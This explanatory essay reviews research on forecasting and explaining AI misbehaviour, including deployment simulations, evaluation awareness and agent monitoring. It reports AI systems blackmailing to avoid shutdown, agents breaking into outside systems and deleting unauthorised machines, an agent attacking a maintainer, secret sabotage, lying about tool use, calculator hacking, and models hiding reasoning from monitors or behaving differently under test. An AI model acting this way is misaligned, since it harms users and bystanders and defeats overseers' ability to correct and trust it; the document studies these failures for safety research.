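Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. The weight is then 0.001. If 50 of 500 samples from the altered model contain that answer, the estimate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples had come from the original model, most likely none would have contained the answer. The method needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

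### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that appear when a model is used at a much larger scale than it was tested. Their method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 can look safe in a test that asks it once.

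If users send *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one failure is the aggregate risk:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. Adding a single query with a 20% chance raises this to 28%. A few queries can therefore account for much of the risk. A larger deployment will include queries more likely to elicit the behaviour than any in the test, so predicting its risk requires estimating how high those probabilities will be.

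Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. It shows that the largest values from many different distributions come to follow one of three standard patterns. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. If *ψ*<sub>*n*</sub> is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then

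log(1/*n*) = *aψ*<sub>*n*</sub> + *b*

They find *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger *n*. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the largest probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 1.5:

| Queries | Largest elicitation probability to expect | As a fraction |
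|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−2.67</sup> | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10<sup>−1.78</sup> | about 1 in 60 |

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones.

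These forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test worded slightly differently from real use could give a badly wrong forecast. The developer also has to name the behaviour in advance.

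### Trials unlike real use

Developers often choose test questions because they are difficult or because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its hardest questions do not represent ordinary use. Similarly, red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, can show where a model fails but not how likely anyone is to encounter the failure (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). That paper's method does produce a probability, but for artificially generated prompts.

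OpenAI's deployment simulation uses real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Use an automated audit to look for kinds of misconduct that nobody has recorded before.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed set of graders. The resulting rates are the forecast.
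5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They first tested whether the method could predict if a type of misconduct would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts.

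Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were about extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one had failed on any prompt, so the test couldn't indicate a direction of change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better, but the gap may be narrower than the one between 92% and 54%.

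Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misconduct. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the results. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. This selection from the results, in cases per 100,000 answers, includes some of its best and worst forecasts:

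| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which no one could have predicted from the old rate alone. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would fall, when the real rate tripled, and its predicted rate was 21 times too low. A developer relying on that forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

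Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, such as how tools respond. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real set-up, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since changed the system, but it acknowledges that those changes also prevented a fair check of its forecasts for GPT-5.5. Its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but given the earlier miss, that result needs to be confirmed in real use.

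Tests that use real conversations can still miss rare events. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misconduct has to be more common than that to be discovered, at about 1 in 35,000, because the audit requires at least ten examples in roughly 700,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

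The conversations in the ChatGPT study are also less varied than OpenAI's full traffic, because the study left out business customers, outside software built on the models, and conversations with attached files. A new model may attract new uses, as Bing's chatbot did in 2023, and conversations with the old model can't include them.

Outsiders don't have access to private chats, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023–24. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is accurate enough to help an independent auditor, although OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their conversations may leave out sensitive subjects.

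### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.2 could recognise tests by asking it to label complete conversations and task records as either real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones and 98.9–100% of those from standard tests. The standard tests were easy to recognise because they contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

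A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2–26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. In simulations that replayed real conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one, so this method reduces the problem considerably.

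Some evidence suggests that this awareness changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which the rate of covert misconduct changed when researchers added thoughts about being in a test to a model's chain of thought, or removed them. It also cites a finding that models often behave more safely when they mention a test. Good test results may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use.

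Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios that gave Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the system card extract in Willison (2025), the model had often written that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Transformer, an AI publication, reports that the outside testing group Apollo reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Apollo warned that the model recognised the tests so often that low rates of misconduct "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

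Counting these remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, makes this point about its own measurements. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises an Anthropic analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations. The analysis suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, without always mentioning it.

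Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is real may act carelessly. It is more dangerous when a model makes this mistake outside a test, as Mythos 5 did when it treated the public internet as a simulation. No developer has shown, in any of the nine cases, that a model avoided detection before release by recognising a test. Evaluation awareness is a good reason to doubt favourable test results, but so far it is a weak explanation for these cases.

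### Behaviour that nobody measured

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update, and it overruled the testers who felt something was off. Before GPT-5.1, no one would have thought to count a model's mentions of goblins. Such habits are easy to measure once a company knows about them, but finding them requires a search that doesn't depend on a list of known faults.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models after release to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. The models assess whether ChatGPT caused this, quote the evidence, rate the severity from 0 to 7 and group similar cases. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models.

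A fixed test might include none of the following situations. A user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named a different earthquake, and kept saying there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Another user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation. A third user waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it could not do.

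OpenAI compared several models as judges, using conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 found more of the real problems with fewer false alarms than the older o3, which did better than o1. The judges also picked out differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without any hint about what to look for. This is a useful check, but users had already noticed those differences.

A search that starts from unhappy users can miss faults that users like or don't notice. People generally like flattery, so the sycophantic update might have produced fewer signs of unhappiness than an ordinary version. Calculator hacking would also leave few such signs. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users had apparently not noticed, but these were still in conversations where the user's mood had worsened.

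The audit in deployment simulation can look for unknown faults before release and does not depend on users being dissatisfied. Williams and colleagues found that it would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. However, they ran this check after the release and on only one fault, which was fairly common. The remaining difficulty, described in *PosteriorBench* (2026), is that users send a model more queries, and more varied ones, than its testers do.

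### Agents that act for hours

The ChatGPT version of deployment simulation regenerates one answer, but the Claude agents that broke into outside systems worked for 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. As in the long wargames, small risks add up over many actions. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a serious mistake, about 16% of 1,800-action runs would include at least one.

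Replaying an agent's work is also dangerous if its tools are live, since the test could delete files or send data to outsiders. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to imitate the tools' responses. This model has the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was then, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some services. In a study of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, a third model compared real runs with imitations and picked which was real. It picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

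OpenAI used this replay method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.5 in coding work. It then monitored the model's internal use and found a rise of similar size. In one reported case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them. The match between the forecast and the monitoring is the best evidence that replay can predict misconduct by agents. However, the graders assessed only the last turn of each run, and some of the replayed tasks came from employees using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

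Simulating ordinary coding tasks before release probably would not have caught the break-ins by Claude. Such tasks seldom resemble a security exercise with an unreachable target, and a simulated internet might never have given the model a way out. The incidents were also rare, at about one in 47,000 runs in Anthropic's first search. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 tasks. Even if those tasks had led to break-ins as often as Anthropic's exercises did, a simulation of that size would have produced none about a third of the time.

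The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues is impractical here for a different reason. Estimating one elicitation probability could require thousands of complete runs, each lasting many hours. Researchers could reduce the computation by dividing a run into stages, estimating the chance of passing each one, and multiplying those chances. Eshra and colleagues do something similar for single answers. If 1 run in 100 leaves its test environment, 1 in 20 of those finds a real company, and 1 in 10 of those attacks it, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000. Each stage is common enough to measure separately, provided researchers know which stages to look for.

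A targeted test could have been much smaller. In Anthropic's later simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. At that rate, three runs would almost certainly have produced at least one such action. Anthropic knew by then what to look for, but the result suggests that the earlier tests needed the right scenario more than extra trials.

The other option is to watch complete runs as they happen. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor has reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs and flags problems within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported and others they had not. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all outside use that involves tools.

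Thirty minutes is quick compared with a 34-hour run, but it may be too slow to prevent harm, since Mythos 5's malicious package reached outside systems in less than an hour. Monitors can also accept a model's excuses, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which will make this kind of monitoring harder.

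After its security incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

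## Which general explanations fit which cases

Testers can look for a behaviour more easily if they know what tends to cause it. Researchers have proposed several general causes: a faulty score, a lesson the developers did not intend to teach, a character from the training text, inconsistency, and human error. A case can have more than one of these causes, but each needs a different fix.

### A wrong score

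*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but not as intended. When the objective is a training score, this is called reward hacking. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, so the human judges thought it had grasped the object.

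Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's move 37 on the same spectrum as the upturned block. In both cases the program found an unusual way to score well, but AlphaGo's score matched what its builders wanted. They also warn that a better learning algorithm may exploit a flaw in the score that a weaker one would never find.

This explanation fits the goblins in ChatGPT's Nerdy answers well, because OpenAI found a reward that usually scored creature words higher. It does not explain why KataGo loses to the ring attack, since KataGo's reward for winning was correct. It also does not explain the goblins in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply.

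### A right score and a wrong lesson

A model can receive correct feedback and still learn the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe models that competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward only by collecting a coin. In training, reaching the end of the level nearly always meant getting the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end rather than to collect the coin.

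Shah and colleagues studied another agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It gained points for a correct visit and lost points for a wrong one. During training it could often follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it too. It kept losing points, although it could observe its losses, and scored less than it would have by moving at random.

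Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by applying the original training score to the bad behaviour. If the behaviour scores high, the scoring was wrong, and if it scores low, the model learned the wrong lesson from sound scoring. This test requires good training records. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues could not classify the case because OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have rewarded that answer.

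Emergent misalignment closely resembles these cases because the training examples fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one, and the model learns the broad one. The match is imperfect because the researchers chose bad examples on purpose, although they did not ask for the praise of Nazis that the model produced.

KataGo is a poor fit here too, because it still plays to win. It misjudges whether its ring is safe, which is a failure of ability rather than a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this distinction matters. A better model of the world should reduce failures of ability, but it could make a wrong goal more harmful by improving the plans for reaching it. More search helped KataGo but did not eliminate the weakness.

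More varied training can prevent a wrong lesson. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields when the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games did not. It is hard to know what to vary, because some features never change in training and nobody thinks of them. If Anthropic's suspicion about Claude Mythos 5 is right, one such feature was that the websites in its training tasks were imitations.

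### A character from the training text

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot's threats or pleas are best understood as lines spoken by a character. The model keeps many possible characters open, rather than having a fixed one of its own, and narrows them down as the conversation continues. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot does not settle on an object at the start. A user who regenerates the final answer may therefore get a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

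The role-play explanation fits Bing's chatbot, which its proponents discuss directly. The rejected lover and the AI that attacks humans to save itself are both familiar from fiction, so a conversation that starts to resemble such a story can lead the model to play either character. The explanation also fits Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* cites as an example of how poorly developers understand the sources of a model's character. It does not apply to KataGo, which learned by playing against itself and had no text from which to learn characters.

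Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models and were unsure how far their account applies after post-training. Marks and colleagues extend it to finished assistants, but they report some evidence that is hard to reconcile with it. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then corrected itself, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but if we treat every unhumanlike answer as a failed performance, no answer could count against the theory.

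In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide the assistant's next task. When heads meant a task Claude likes and tails meant one it dislikes, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model showed no such preference on average. The assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's, so a strict version of the theory, in which the model only predicts what each speaker would say, is probably wrong.

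### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment is a useful test of the role-play explanation because its scenario resembles a film plot. Palat describes the set-up in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Claude Opus 4 had access to the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge. The messages revealed that the company planned to shut the model down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. Models from other companies also behaved badly in such tests.

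In 2026 Anthropic gave the original source as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) summed this up as Claude doing "what the stories said it would do". The research behind the claim is more careful. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three causes:

- Safety training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake.
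- Training for other skills had generalised badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do.

The researchers think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail largely because the scenario differed from its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, whereas the scenario involved an agent with tools.

One piece of evidence comes from a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. This suggests that safety training had attached partly to the character called Claude. The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and invented stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on a large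 set of this material lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The stories show that text about AI can change the behaviour, but not that stories about evil AI caused it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. The evidence against the other two causes is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved behaviour, but they used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result reveals little about training for other skills.

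A more direct test is to remove the suspect text before pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant, then asked it to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. For some scenarios, they had written extra training documents in which an AI chose well or badly. They wrote none for the others, to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices.

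| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Ordinary text about AI therefore makes these models choose worse. But the ordinary model's 45% rate of bad choices is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it does not show a strong tendency to choose badly. Good examples had a large effect that generalised, unlike the small effect of extra bad examples.

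After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and Claude may differ. Still, the best-supported reading is that text about AI contributed to the blackmail and a gap in safety training allowed it. Human characters in fiction also blackmail people to save themselves, so role-play could be the right explanation even if stories about evil AI are only part of the source.

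Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) also object to the scenario itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they point out that it closed off other ways of reaching the goal, put strong pressure on the model and otherwise encouraged blackmail. The experiment shows that a model can blackmail someone, but gives little idea of how often this would happen in ordinary use. They compare the model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster on stage does not predict how the actor will behave at home.

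The comparison is less reassuring for an agent with real tools. Shanahan and colleagues noted that someone who loses money to a chatbot will not care that it was playing a part. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

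Lynch and colleagues also tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a simulated AI company and secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Of the eleven other models tested, only one did so, and only once. This is not a fair comparison between models, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

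Later Claude models do far better on the original blackmail test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, which makes that score weaker evidence than it looks. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

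### Inconsistent failures

All the explanations so far assume that a model fails in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether it does. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model always fails in the same way and 1 when its failures have no common direction.

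The longer models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. When the researchers divided the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 made more consistent errors than smaller versions on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

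This explanation fits the nuclear advice in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where a model asked the same question five times often gave different recommendations. It fits sycophancy badly, because flattering answers all err in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They believe their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective, and worry that bias would dominate where such flaws exist.

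Their measure also has a drawback when applied to misconduct, because a failure can score high for being irregular even if it is purposeful. If a run counts as 1 when the model does something harmful and 0 when it does not, and harm occurs in a share *p* of runs, then with squared errors the total error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*. Mythos 5, which took severely harmful actions in 82% of simulated security exercises, would score 0.18, and Opus 4.6, at 21%, would score 0.79. A model that carried out a careful plan to deceive its users in one run out of ten would score 0.9.

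### Accidents and over-interpretation

Some surprises come from the organisation around the model. The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures in complex systems "normal accidents" when small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Grok's posts about Hitler were close to this by xAI's account, which says that an update restored old instructions and Grok followed them when replying in hateful threads. OpenAI's sycophantic update also combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Emergent misalignment fits this explanation poorly because it appears in small, deliberate experiments where no organisation has broken down.

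People can also see intention where there is none. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Herb Terrace later recorded all the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

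They find similar weaknesses in research on AI: anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes intent. For example, a researcher suggested the website TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the browser, yet the well-known story is that the model decided to hire a worker there and lied to him about being blind. For tests in which a model resists being switched off, they propose a more mundane control. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, mention that another is better, and see whether it wavers between the instructions in the same way.

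Over-interpretation explains the public reaction to the US Air Force drone story well, because the simulation never happened. It can't explain results that persist under proper controls, such as the difference between models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code. It can also make a model look better than it is, as when Anthropic at first took Claude's stated reasons for the security incidents at face value.

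### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies that a different change should reduce the bad behaviour most:

| Change, with everything else kept the same | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Correct the training score | Specification gaming |
| Keep the score and train on more varied situations | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Give the model another name or character | Role-play |
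| Combine the answers from several attempts | Incoherence |
| Repair the permissions and instructions | Accident |

Combining attempts reduces error because averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n* and doesn't change the bias. It is rarely practical for agents, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident, giving the model clearer information changed its behaviour, which supports the accident explanation. But other models behaved better in the same set-up, so the set-up can't be the whole cause.

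Role-play and reward hacking lead to different predictions about a model that has learned to cheat. If it has learned to play a dishonest character, it should also misbehave on tasks that aren't scored, and giving it a new character should change its behaviour. If it has learned to pursue scores, it should behave well when it sees no score, whatever its character. Researchers could test this with four versions of one task, pairing the model's usual character and a different one with both a visible score and no visible score. In Anthropic's two studies of models that learned to cheat, misconduct spread widely in the first, which favours role-play, but not in the second, which favours reward hacking.

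Other pairs of explanations are compatible. Goal misgeneralisation describes how a model can learn too broad a lesson from insecure code, and according to the persona theory, that lesson is a bad character. A faulty score can also affect which character a model adopts. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention, even though none of those characters has that aim. Correcting any one character would then achieve little, because training would reward another that held attention equally well.
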